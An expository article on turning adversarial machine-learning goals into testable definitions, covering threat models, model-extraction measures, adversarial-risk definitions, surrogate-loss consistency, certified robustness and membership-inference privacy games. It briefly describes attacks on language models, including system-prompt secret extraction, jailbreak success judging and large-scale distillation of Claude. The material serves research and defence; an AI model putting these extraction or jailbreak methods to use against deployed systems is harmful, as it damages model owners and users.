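# How adversarial goals in machine learning are turned into testable definitions

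## From a loose aim to a testable goal

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and defences against those attacks. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numerical settings (its parameters, or weights) fitted to examples during training. Anyone who can alter the examples, choose the inputs or study the outputs may be able to exploit that dependence on data. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) divide the targets into predictive systems, such as a classifier that sorts files into malicious and benign, and generative systems, such as the language models behind chatbots. They count more than 11,000 papers in the field on one preprint server alone between 2021 and July 2024.

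An adversarial goal is an attacker's aim before anyone has stated it exactly, such as fooling a classifier, learning who was in the training data, making an assistant do harm, or stealing a model. Such a goal is too loose to test. Two teams can both report that they "stole" a model but measure different things, so they can't tell whose attack was better. To compare the attacks, someone has to replace the goal with a rule for deciding whether each attempt succeeded.

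### Threat models

A threat model is a set of stated assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) gave an influential early version, which took the attacker's goals from conventional computer security. Attacks on confidentiality or privacy extract information about the model or its training data, such as whether the data included a particular patient's record. Attacks on integrity produce outputs the attacker chooses, such as a face-recognition system accepting a stranger. Attacks on availability make a system slow, erratic or unusable. One of the paper's examples is an image that makes a self-driving car stop and block a highway.

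Later schemes keep this structure and add to it. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues include misuse, in which the attacker gets around the developer's restrictions on harmful uses. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) covers language models that act through software tools. It adds the attacker's position (an outsider, a legitimate user or a supplier of components) and persistence (whether the attack is one interaction or a long campaign).

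Even a single goal such as "make the model wrong" covers several narrower goals. An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong answer, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one. *The Attack Generator* (Assion, Schlicht and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes such goals for attacks on a self-driving car's camera software, which labels every pixel of a street scene. The attacker might want the software to mislabel as many pixels as possible, to show an empty street regardless of the actual scene, to show the true scene without its pedestrians, or to make pedestrians look smaller and so farther away. An attack could do very well at one of these and fail at the rest.

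An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between, knowing perhaps the architecture but not the parameters. Capabilities are separate from knowledge, since an attacker who can read the parameters may be unable to change them. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish six capabilities: control over the training data, its labels, the model, the inputs at the time of use, and the source code, and the ability to send queries.

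In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) use Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography, to decide how much a defender should assume the attacker knows. The defender should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and keep secret only things that are easy to replace, such as a key. A defence that holds against a white-box attacker also holds against a black-box one, but the reverse isn't necessarily true.

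"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" explains why a threat model is part of a defence's claim: without one, proposed defences are often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". Suppose a developer announces that a classifier is robust. If the claim covers every conceivable attacker, it is false at once, because someone who can flip bits in the model's memory, or swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, will always win. If the developer can decide after each break which attackers the claim covered, no break ever counts against it. If the developer instead promises that the classifier will withstand any change of Euclidean length up to 1.5, a successful attack of length 1.4 refutes the claim. An attack longer than 1.5 but small by another measure, such as the largest change to any one pixel, does not refute it, though it may show that the defence is of little practical use.

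Researchers often leave the threat model undefined. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that only a small fraction defined one. For most of the others, the reviewers had to infer it from the experimental set-up. Some papers stated a threat model but included no experiment that matched it.

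### From a harm to a number

Researchers make several decisions when they turn a feared harm into a published number, and a mistake in any of them produces a precise measurement of the wrong thing. A malware scanner is a useful example because the habits researchers formed while working on images suit it poorly.

The harm is that malicious software runs on customers' machines. Even at this step, a defender can make the mistake of guarding against an attack that nobody has much reason to carry out. Carlini and colleagues give the example of altered road signs, which are common in the literature, and say that real attackers may have little financial motive to make self-driving cars misread them.

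The attacker's goal is to get a malicious program classified as benign. The defender may not care at all about the opposite error, in which a harmless program is flagged as malicious, so a test that counts every misclassification mixes relevant attacks with irrelevant ones.

The next part of the definition is the success condition, the exact rule that decides whether an attempt achieved the goal. An attack on the scanner succeeds only if the scanner outputs "benign" and the altered file still does its damage. Without the second requirement, an attacker could succeed by deleting the malicious code. The rule is harder to write for language models because their output is free text. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), the attacker tries to extract a secret from the hidden instructions that an application's owner gives a chatbot, and succeeds only if the exact secret string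 appears in a reply. Anyone can apply that rule and get the same result, but a reply that reveals all but the last character counts as a failed attack. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), an attack succeeds if a judge (the person, rule or model that decides whether an output meets the condition) labels the reply harmful or partly harmful. This condition is closer to the harm people fear, but the judge's mistakes affect how many attacks are counted as successful.

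The attack space is the set of inputs or actions open to the attacker. With images, researchers usually allow any change smaller than a bound ε under some measure of distance, assuming that such a small change doesn't alter the correct answer. With malware, the attacker may rewrite as much of the file as they like, provided it still works. An attack space that is too narrow excludes attacks that would succeed in practice, while one that is too wide includes changes that alter the correct answer. Carlini and colleagues concede that distance bounds match real threats poorly, but defend them as an exercise because a system that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the system will withstand attacks in those settings.

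Then someone has to choose the quantity to report. A common choice is adversarial risk, the probability that a randomly drawn input has some permitted change that lets the attacker succeed. For a classifier f, inputs x with true labels y, and a distance D, this is

Pr over (x, y) of [ there is an x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y ].

Another choice is the average distance to the nearest input that fools the model. This measure can rank systems in the opposite order from the attacker's success rate within a fixed distance. For example, classifier A might fail at distance 1 on half its inputs and at distance 9 on the other half, while classifier B fails at distance 4 on every input. A looks more robust by average distance, which is 5 for A and 4 for B. But an attacker limited to distance 2 succeeds on half of A's inputs and none of B's.

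Adversarial risk is also hard to compute, because it depends on the worst point in each neighbourhood and random sampling seldom lands there. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails once in a billion. An exhaustive search is usually infeasible, so testers run the strongest attacks they have and report the results. These give only a lower limit on the risk, because a successful attack proves a weakness but the attacks may fail where better ones would succeed.

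A search for such an attack needs some signal of progress. Success and failure provide almost none, since a slight change to an input usually leaves the label where it was. Designers therefore put a surrogate objective in place of the success condition: a smoother quantity that is easier to optimise. Assion and colleagues write a typical one as the choice of a change δ that minimises

(1/N) Σ ℓ(F(xᵢ + δ), tᵢ) + γ‖δ‖.

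Here F is the model, xᵢ is one of N inputs, and tᵢ is the wrong output the attacker wants for it. The loss ℓ shrinks as the model's output approaches tᵢ, and attackers commonly use the developer's training loss. The last term penalises large changes, and γ sets how strongly. When N = 1, the attacker seeks a change for one picture, while a large N means seeking a single change meant to work on many.

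The surrogate does not always track the success condition. The average loss may fall because a few inputs moved a long way, while most labels do not change. A worse case is gradient masking, where a defence distorts the gradients that the search follows without removing any of the inputs that fool the model. The measured risk then drops because the attack fails, but the true risk is unchanged.

### "Steal the model"

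Consider a company that sells access to a model without releasing it. An attacker sends inputs, collects the answers and trains a copy on them. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separate the things such an attacker could be after. Write O for the company's model (the victim) and Ô for the copy:

- **Task accuracy** is the probability that Ô(x) = y, the true label, when x comes from the task the model was built for.
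- **Fidelity** is the probability that Ô(x) = O(x), when x comes from whatever distribution of inputs the attacker cares about.
- **Functional equivalence** means that Ô(x) = O(x) for every possible input.

"High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks" treats an exact copy of a model's weights as a strawman goal. In a ReLU network, a common type, doubling the weights and bias feeding into a neuron and halving the weights leading out of it doesn't change the network's outputs, so an attacker can't tell from queries which version the original model uses.

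Now take 100 inputs, each belonging to one of two classes, and a victim that errs on 10 of them. Suppose the copy also errs on 10, but a different 10. Both models score 90% accuracy. On the victim's 10 errors the copy is right, so the models disagree; on the copy's 10 errors the victim is right, so they disagree again. They agree on the remaining 80. Other copies of the same victim come out differently:

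| The copy's errors | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| A different 10 inputs | 90% | 80% |
| The same 10 inputs as the victim | 90% | 100% |
| None | 100% | 90% |

A thief who wants a working product without paying to develop it has no reason to prefer one of the 90% accurate copies over the other. The thief would like the flawless copy best, even though it matches the victim less closely than the copy that repeats every mistake. Jagielski and colleagues contrast this attacker with one doing reconnaissance, who wants a copy to practice on before a later attack. That attacker needs the copy with the matching errors, because the copy that errs elsewhere differs from the victim on a fifth of the inputs, including all ten that the victim gets wrong.

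Attackers who copy a model for reconnaissance may need different things from the copy. Someone preparing inputs to fool the victim cares more about whether the two models agree on altered inputs than on ordinary ones. Oliynyk and colleagues list a further measure for this, transferability, which is how many of the inputs crafted to fool the copy also fool the victim. Someone attempting membership inference, which means deciding whether a given record was in the training data, wants the copy to reproduce the victim's degree of confidence. The table has no measure for this.

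Agreement with the victim model on 100 out of 100 inputs does not show that a copy is functionally equivalent to it. Jagielski and colleagues tested copies of a model that classifies small pictures of clothing, made by an attacker who had the victim's exact training set. The copies agreed with the victim on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures, but on only 67.1% of pictures altered to fool the victim and 60.2% of random noise inputs. Fidelity measured on one distribution of inputs can therefore greatly overestimate agreement for an attacker who uses another.

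The same paper proves that testing full equivalence is NP-hard even when the tester holds both sets of weights, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. It also constructs networks that an attacker could copy perfectly only with an impractically large number of queries, because their output is non-zero only on a tiny, hidden fraction of inputs. But a goal that is infeasible in general can still be practical under stated assumptions. Given access to very precise outputs, the paper's attack recovers the weights of networks with a single hidden layer, up to changes that don't affect the network's behaviour.

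Accuracy, the easiest of these goals, still needs a threshold for success. "High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks" counts an attack as successful if the attacker's copy beats a model trained on ImageNet's own public labels. In the paper's largest experiment, the victim model, trained on a billion Instagram images, scored 84.2% on the ImageNet benchmark of 1,000 image classes. Using the victim's answers for a tenth of the public training images, the copy reached 64.5%, against 62.5% for the comparison model. The attack therefore succeeded by the paper's criterion, but it would have fallen almost 20 points short if the copy had been required to match the victim's accuracy.

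The same ambiguity has carried over to language models. *JudgeStealer* (2026) separates attacks that copy a model's behaviour from attacks that recover internal components such as weights or architecture. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran six behaviour-copying attacks with the same victim, starting model for the copy, and number of queries. The ranking of the attacks depended on whether the copies were scored on capability or fidelity.

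Commercial rivals seem to want capability. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models, in order to improve their own models. A laboratory with that aim gains nothing by reproducing Claude's mistakes. Eight months later, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99%. This figure uses the amount of data taken as a proxy for harm. It doesn't measure how much weaker the rivals' models became, which is harder to observe from outside.

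### Kinds of evidence

Once a goal has an exact form, researchers can study it using several kinds of evidence. A proof covers every attacker that fits its assumptions, but no others. Carlini and colleagues point out that proofs of robustness generally hold only for a specific set of examples, with no guarantee for a new one. Proofs are also scarce. Vassilev and colleagues note that the algorithms in wide use have no security proofs of the strongest cryptographic kind, so most defences rely on experience of what appears to work. A controlled experiment can establish that an attack or defence worked under given conditions, and sometimes why. Retests by people trying to break a published defence can show that it fails, but can't prove it secure. Checks of the measurement, such as comparing a judge's verdicts with those of careful human readers, show whether a success rate reflects the goal.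 Observing deployed systems shows what real attackers do, but usually not how many attempts went unnoticed. Reviewing studies side by side can establish which reported rates use the same definition and can therefore be compared. Where people disagree about what the goal means, as they do over "harm", an argument can show what a definition leaves out, but not how often the omission matters.

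## Definitions and proofs about misclassified inputs

A proof that a classifier resists attack has to start from an exact definition of a successful attack. The formula for adversarial risk in the previous section compares the prediction on the changed input x′ with y, the true label of the original input. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, give a more general version, the average over the data of the worst loss within distance ε:

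L(f) = E over (x, y) of [ max over x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x′), y) ].

If the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, L(f) equals the probability in the earlier formula. Both versions assume that ε is small enough that no permitted change alters the true label.

### Three ways to count a success

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in the literature by what they compare the prediction f(x′) with. Write c(x) for the true label of x. A permitted change from x to x′ succeeds under each definition as follows:

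- **Error region:** f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The classifier is wrong about the changed input.
- **Prediction change:** f(x′) ≠ f(x). The classifier's answer differs from its answer on the original input.
- **Corrupted instance:** f(x′) ≠ c(x). The classifier's answer differs from the true label of the original input.

Adversarial risk is then the probability that a random x has such an x′ within the attacker's budget. The formula in the previous section is the corrupted-instance version of this risk.

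If no permitted change alters the true label, the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions coincide. If the classifier is also right about every original input, the prediction-change definition coincides with them too. Neither condition holds in general, but Diochnos and colleagues consider both reasonable in some settings, such as when altered pictures look the same to people as the originals and the classifier labels the originals correctly.

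A small example shows how much the definitions can differ. Inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the true label is positive above 0. The learned classifier labels inputs positive only above 0.3, and the attacker can move an input by up to 0.2. Without an attack, the classifier mislabels inputs between 0 and 0.3, which is 0.3 of a total length of 2, or 15%.

Under the error-region definition, the attacker succeeds by moving the input anywhere between 0 and 0.3. This is possible for inputs from −0.2 to 0.5, so the risk is 0.7/2 = 35%. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the attacker succeeds on a positive input by moving it below 0.3, which is possible from 0 to 0.5. A negative input would have to move above 0.3, which is too far for a move of 0.2. The risk is therefore 0.5/2 = 25%. Under the prediction-change definition, the attacker has to move the input across 0.3 in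 either direction, which is possible from 0.1 to 0.5, so the risk is 0.4/2 = 20%.

The inputs between −0.2 and 0 account for the gap between 35% and 25%. The classifier correctly labels them negative, but when the attacker pushes them just above 0, where the right answer is positive, the classifier still answers "negative". The inputs between 0 and 0.1 account for the gap between 25% and 20%, because the classifier already gets them wrong and the attacker can't move them far enough to change that. Diochnos and colleagues also describe a stricter definition by Suggala and colleagues, which requires the answer to differ from both true labels and subtracts the error rate without attack. It gives 10% here.

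The definitions can also rank classifiers differently. Here is the same calculation for two more classifiers:

| Classifier | Error region | Corrupted instance | Prediction change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.3 | 35% | 25% | 20% |
| Threshold at 0 (always right) | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Always answers "negative" | 60% | 50% | 0% |

Under the prediction-change definition, the classifier that ignores its input is the best of the three. The classifier that is never wrong has a risk of 20% under two of the definitions, because the correct answer changes at 0. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because under it a perfect classifier has zero risk and every successful attack causes a misclassification. Its drawback is that someone has to know the true label of each input the attacker creates.

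Diochnos and colleagues found larger gaps in a slightly richer problem. Each input is a string of 100 random bits, and the true label is positive if a particular set of bits, for example 20 of them, are all 1. A standard learning algorithm starts by requiring all 100 bits to be 1, and drops a requirement whenever a positive example violates it. Only about one string in a million is positive, so the 7,232 training examples almost always contained none and the algorithm kept all 100 requirements. The resulting classifier is rarely wrong on random inputs, since "negative" is nearly always right. An attacker has to turn every 0 into a 1 to change the classifier's answer, which takes about 50 flips on average, but can make the answer wrong by setting only the 20 relevant bits to 1, which takes about 10. The classifier therefore looks five times as robust under the prediction-change definition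 as under the error-region definition.

### A limit on every classifier

Diochnos and colleagues use the error-region definition to prove a limit that applies to any classifier with some errors, whatever the true labels are. Inputs are again uniform over strings of n bits, and distance is the number of bits changed. For large n, an attacker can raise the error rate from μ to μ′ by changing about

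√n · (Φ⁻¹(μ′) − Φ⁻¹(μ)) / 2

bits, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Going from 1% error to 50% takes fewer than 1.17√n bits, and going to 99% takes fewer than 2.34√n. For a string of 10,000 bits, 117 changes, just over 1% of the string, are enough to make the classifier wrong half the time. The paper also gives looser constants, 1.52 and 3.04, that hold for every n.

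The proof concerns the error region, the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If the attacker can make r changes, this set grows to include everything within r bits of it. An isoperimetric inequality, related to the fact that a circle has the shortest boundary for its area, implies that among regions of the same size, balls around a single string grow the slowest. One such ball contains all strings with at most k ones. A random string of 10,000 bits has 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so 1% of strings have at most about 4,884 ones. Enlarging the ball of those strings by 116 bits adds every string with up to 5,000 ones, so it then contains half of all strings.

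Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover distributions like those of photographs or speech. The theorem also proves only that a damaging change exists, and finding one may be computationally infeasible. The change may work by altering the true label, as it did for the inputs just below 0 in the earlier example. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi prove a similar bound for Gaussian inputs, using prediction change. Their bound guarantees that the attacker can change the model's answer, but the new answer may not be wrong.

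### When a surrogate loss leads to the right classifier

Adversarial risk is hard to minimise directly, so developers minimise a surrogate objective instead. In a problem with two classes, the classifier computes a score f(x) and labels the input positive if the score is above zero. With a surrogate loss function φ, the loss is φ(f(x)) for a positive input and φ(−f(x)) for a negative one, so it falls as the score moves towards the correct side. A common choice is the hinge loss, φ(α) = max(0, 1 − α). In adversarial training, where developers train on attacked inputs, the loss for each input is the highest loss at any point within distance ε of it.

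A surrogate loss is consistent if, for every data distribution, driving the average loss to its minimum also drives the error rate to its minimum. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) extends this definition to the adversarial setting. A loss is adversarially consistent if driving its average worst-case value to the minimum always drives adversarial risk, in the corrupted-instance sense, to its minimum.

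In ordinary classification, many familiar losses are consistent. A loss is convex if its graph never rises above the line segment between any two of its points. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) restates the classical result that a convex loss is consistent exactly when it has a well-defined negative slope at zero, as the hinge loss does. This can be proved one input at a time, by finding the score with the lowest expected loss given the probability that the label at x is positive, then checking that the score's sign gives the best prediction. This method doesn't work under attack, because the loss at x depends on the scores at every point within ε. Nearby inputs share some of those points, so choosing the best score for one input affects the loss at others.

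Frank and Niles-Weed adapt an example from Meunier and colleagues in which every convex loss fails as a surrogate for adversarial risk. Positive and negative inputs are both uniform over the same ball, so the two labels are equally likely at every point, and the attacker can move any input to any other point in the ball. The lowest possible adversarial risk is 50%, which a classifier achieves by giving the same answer everywhere. Another classifier gives a score of +0.01 at the exact centre and −0.01 everywhere else. The attacker moves negative inputs to the centre and positive inputs away from it, so this classifier is always wrong. But its worst-case hinge loss is 1.01 for each input, and the lowest possible average is 1. Replacing 0.01 with 0.001 lowers the loss to 1.001, and smaller scores bring it arbitrarily close to 1, while the adversarial risk stays at 100%.

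Frank and Niles-Weed prove that this is the only obstacle. A loss is adversarially consistent exactly when some α satisfies

½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) < φ(0).

In other words, when both labels are equally likely, a score away from zero must have a lower average loss than a score of zero. No convex loss meets this condition, because convexity means that the average of the losses at α and −α is never below the loss at zero. The ρ-margin loss, min(1, max(1 − α/ρ, 0)), does meet it: when both labels are equally likely, a score of ρ has an average loss of ½ and a score of zero has a loss of 1. The near-zero scores in the example therefore have about twice the minimum average loss, so they no longer come close to minimising the surrogate. However, this loss is flat for negative α, so its gradient is zero on misclassified inputs and can't show an optimiser how to improve on them.

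The counterexample has two identical classes and an attacker who can reach everything, and Frank calls such distributions atypical. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) ties the consistency of convex losses to whether the best robust classifier is unique, ignoring regions that could go to either class without affecting the risk. For example, if the two classes are bell curves of equal width with means at −1 and 1, the best robust classifier is unique when the attacker's budget is less than 1, half the distance between the means, and isn't unique for larger budgets. It is still not known in general which well-behaved distributions have a unique best classifier.

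Consistency also describes only what happens in the limit. As *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) points out, it doesn't imply that the classifier with the lower surrogate risk has the lower error. Frank proves bounds that partly address this. For the ρ-margin loss, the adversarial risk is at most twice as far above its minimum as the surrogate risk is, so if the surrogate risk is within 0.01 of its minimum, the adversarial risk is within 0.02 of its own. But these minima are over all possible functions, and a real network trained on limited data may not come close to either.

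### Randomised smoothing

Some defences come with a proof for each individual answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) studies a method that turns any classifier f into another classifier g. Given an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to choose when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel. Lecuyer and colleagues had already proposed this defence and proved a weaker guarantee for it.

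Suppose that f assigns noisy copies of x to class A with probability at least p_A, and to any other class with probability at most p_B. Then g answers A for every input within Euclidean distance

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

of x. This distance is the certified radius. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof finds the worst possible f. When the attacker moves x, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Among all classifiers that answer A on 90% of the original cloud, the one that loses the most A answers has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's move. For that classifier, the share of A answers after a move of length d is Φ(1.28 − d/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a move of 0.3 lowers the share from 90% to 75%, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where another class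 could take over. For any longer move, some f with the same probabilities makes g change its answer, so certifying a larger radius requires knowing more about f.

Because the theorem assumes nothing about f, smoothing works with networks too large for exact analysis. But nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. They used a cautious lower limit on p_A, which left at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a false radius. Everyday predictions can use far fewer copies, but the procedure then abstains when the top two classes are close. An attacker can make it abstain with changes inside the certified radius, and the certificate doesn't rule out this attack on availability.

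A certificate by itself rules out only a change in prediction, so researchers combine it with labelled test data to draw conclusions about errors. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and certifies to a radius of at least r. Under the corrupted-instance definition, an attacker with a budget below r can't succeed on any of these inputs, so adversarial risk on the test set is at most 100% minus the certified accuracy. Known attacks give only a lower limit on this risk.

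### Certified accuracy in 2026

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use a different kind of certificate. They build networks whose outputs can't move further than their inputs do, so a small change can't overturn a class that leads by a wide enough margin. This guarantee is certain, whereas smoothing has a small chance of error. The table compares ImageNet results, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1:

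| Method | Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues) | 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| LipNeXt (Hu and colleagues) | 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% |

The LipNeXt figures come from networks with two billion parameters. An earlier network of the same kind certified 14.2% at radius 1.0. Smoothing had certified more than LipNeXt at that radius seven years earlier, although Cohen and colleagues tested only 500 ImageNet pictures. Results are better on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes. Hu and colleagues certify 81.7% of them at radius 0.14 and 55.8% at radius 0.42, and reach 92.7% accuracy without attack.

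Smoothing has also improved. Some newer versions clean up the noisy copies with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classifying them. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that these versions beat its own method on certified accuracy but take 9 to 12 times as long. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing at almost ten times the speed. Some of its results measure distance by adding up the absolute changes to all the pixels. A change that adds up to less than 1 always has a Euclidean length below 1, but the reverse isn't true, so a radius of 1 covers fewer altered pictures under this measure. The paper's percentages therefore can't go in the table above.

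### What a certificate leaves open

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may give users a false sense of security. A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can be wrong. A classifier that always answers "negative" would receive a certificate for every input, including those it misclassifies. Researchers can check answers against the true labels of their test inputs, but the operator of a deployed classifier usually can't. An input that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate. Cullen and colleagues concede that a partial guarantee still improves security. They worry that people will read "guarantee" as complete protection and neglect other defences, but they offer no measurements of how users behave.

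The choice of distance also limits the guarantee. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, each with a range of 255 steps. A Euclidean radius of 1.0 covers a change of 255 steps to one number, 8 steps to each of a thousand numbers, or less than one step to every number. Uesato and colleagues tested ImageNet defences against changes of up to 2 steps to every number. Covering all such changes to a picture of this size requires a Euclidean certificate with a radius of just over 3, and at radius 3.0 Cohen and colleagues certified only 12% of pictures.

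The largest gap is between a small distance and "looks the same". The proofs take the ball of permitted changes as given, but whether the true label is constant inside it depends on human judgement, for which nobody has a formula. A slight rotation or sideways shift can leave a photograph looking the same while changing most of its pixel values, which may put it far outside the certified ball. Cullen and colleagues note that certified radii are also often too small to cover every change that people can't see. Near a real boundary between classes, a small change may instead alter the correct answer. If the certified ball extends across that boundary, the certificate guarantees that the classifier will be wrong on the other side.

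The same radius can also mean different things for different pictures. Cohen and colleagues point out that a high-resolution picture remains recognisable under noise that would ruin a smaller version of it. Sometimes people can't agree on a label. Diochnos and colleagues cite altered images so confusing that a person with little time to look might reasonably answer "I do not know". Such an image has no settled true label to compare with the prediction, as the error-region definition requires.

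## Games and proofs about training-data privacy

A model can reveal information about its training data while answering every question correctly, so definitions based on wrong answers don't cover privacy. Researchers instead define privacy goals with security games, an idea from cryptography. A security game is a random experiment in which a challenger runs the machine-learning system, an adversary tries to learn a secret about it, and a rule determines whether the adversary wins.

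### The membership inference game

Membership inference can be harmful even though it yields a single yes or no. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a particular infection, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns the diagnosis. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define the attack with this game:

1. The challenger draws a training set S of n records, each independently from a distribution D.
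2. The challenger flips a fair coin.
3. On heads, the challenger picks a record z at random from S. On tails, the challenger draws a new record z from D.
4. The challenger trains a model on S.
5. The adversary receives z, the model, n and D, and guesses how the coin landed.

The adversary wins by guessing correctly, which happens half the time by luck alone. Advantage corrects for luck. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!*, give the general formula

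advantage = (Pr[correct guess] − G) / (1 − G),

where G is the probability of guessing correctly without access to the model. With a fair coin, G is ½ and the formula becomes 2 · Pr[correct guess] − 1. This equals the true-positive rate (the share of members that the adversary calls members) minus the false-positive rate (the share of non-members that the adversary calls members). An adversary who flags 60% of members and 10% of non-members is right 75% of the time and has an advantage of 0.5.

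The baseline G matters more when the secret isn't a coin flip. If 90% of patients have the same value for an attribute, an adversary who guesses it correctly 92% of the time has an advantage of only 0.2.

Advantage is also an average, so it can be low even when a few people are seriously harmed. Suppose an attack identifies 1% of members with certainty and calls everyone else a non-member. It is right on 50.5% of challenges and has an advantage of 0.01, but the people it identifies have no membership privacy left. "Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles", which introduced the likelihood-ratio attack, therefore recommends reporting the share of members an attack identifies at a very low false-positive rate.

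### Changing the rules

Researchers have published many variants of this game, and small differences between them can change what a result means. One difference is how the challenge record is chosen. The game measures the average risk if the challenger picks the record at random, the risk to a particular person if that person's record is fixed in advance, and the worst-case risk if the adversary picks it. An adversary would pick an outlier, such as the record of a patient with a very unusual combination of symptoms, because a model probably won't classify that record correctly unless it was in the training data.

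Another difference is the prior, the probability that the challenge record is a member. If a fair coin decides membership, 86% of the records flagged by an adversary who flags 60% of members and 10% of non-members are members. If only 1% of the tested records are members, that share falls to about 6% with the same error rates. Salem and colleagues point out that the advantage computed with a fair coin is an upper limit for every other prior, but it doesn't measure how likely a flagged record is to be a member.

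The adversary's access and goal can also vary. The game above gives the adversary white-box access. A black-box version allows only queries to the model, and may limit their number or return only the most likely label. A poisoning version lets the adversary add records to the training set, as a malicious contributor might. In a user-level version, the adversary guesses whether the training data included a person's whole set of records, which is usually easier than guessing whether it included a particular one of them.

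### An advantage without the model

In step 3, a non-member comes from the whole distribution D, so it may match a record in S. Some published games instead draw non-members only from records outside S. Salem and colleagues give an example in which this change breaks the definition.

Suppose that half of all records are identical blank forms, and the other half are spread evenly over a very large number of distinct records. The training set has ten records. The adversary ignores the model and says "member" whenever the challenge is a blank form. If the challenge comes from the training set, it is a blank form half the time, so the true-positive rate is ½. If the challenge comes from outside the training set, it can be a blank form only when the training set contains none, which has a probability of 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The false-positive rate is therefore below 0.1%, and the advantage is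 just under ½. The adversary would do equally well against a model that gave the same output for every input.

If non-members are drawn from all of D, the challenge is a blank form half the time whichever way the coin lands, so this adversary's advantage is zero. Yeom and colleagues chose that rule so that an adversary could gain an advantage only through the model. However, an adversary who correctly recognises a training record loses the round if the record was a "new" draw that happened to match one in the training set. The highest possible advantage is therefore 1 minus the probability of such a match. In most real datasets a match is very unlikely, so the two rules give nearly the same result.

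### Five privacy goals

Salem and colleagues collected the games in the literature and grouped them by what the adversary wants:

- **Membership inference:** the goal in the game above.
- **Attribute inference:** fill in a missing part of a training record, such as a patient's genotype, from the other parts and the model.
- **Property inference:** learn a fact about the distribution behind the training data. The challenger trains on data from one of two distributions, for example one with 10% women and one with 50%, and the adversary guesses which.
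- **Data reconstruction:** recover a whole training record. In the strictest version, the adversary already knows every other record.
- **Differential privacy distinguishability:** tell apart two datasets that differ in one record. The adversary chooses both datasets, the challenger trains on one of them, and the adversary guesses which.

Attribute inference is hard to score because an adversary can learn facts about people in general from a model. If an adversary learns that patients who need a low dose of a drug usually have a certain gene, it can apply this to anyone, including people whose records were not in the training data. Yeom and colleagues therefore define the adversary's advantage as its success rate on training records minus its success rate on new records from the same distribution. In model inversion, a related attack, the target comes from the population and need not be in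 the training data. Researchers disagree about whether successful model inversion harms anyone's privacy.

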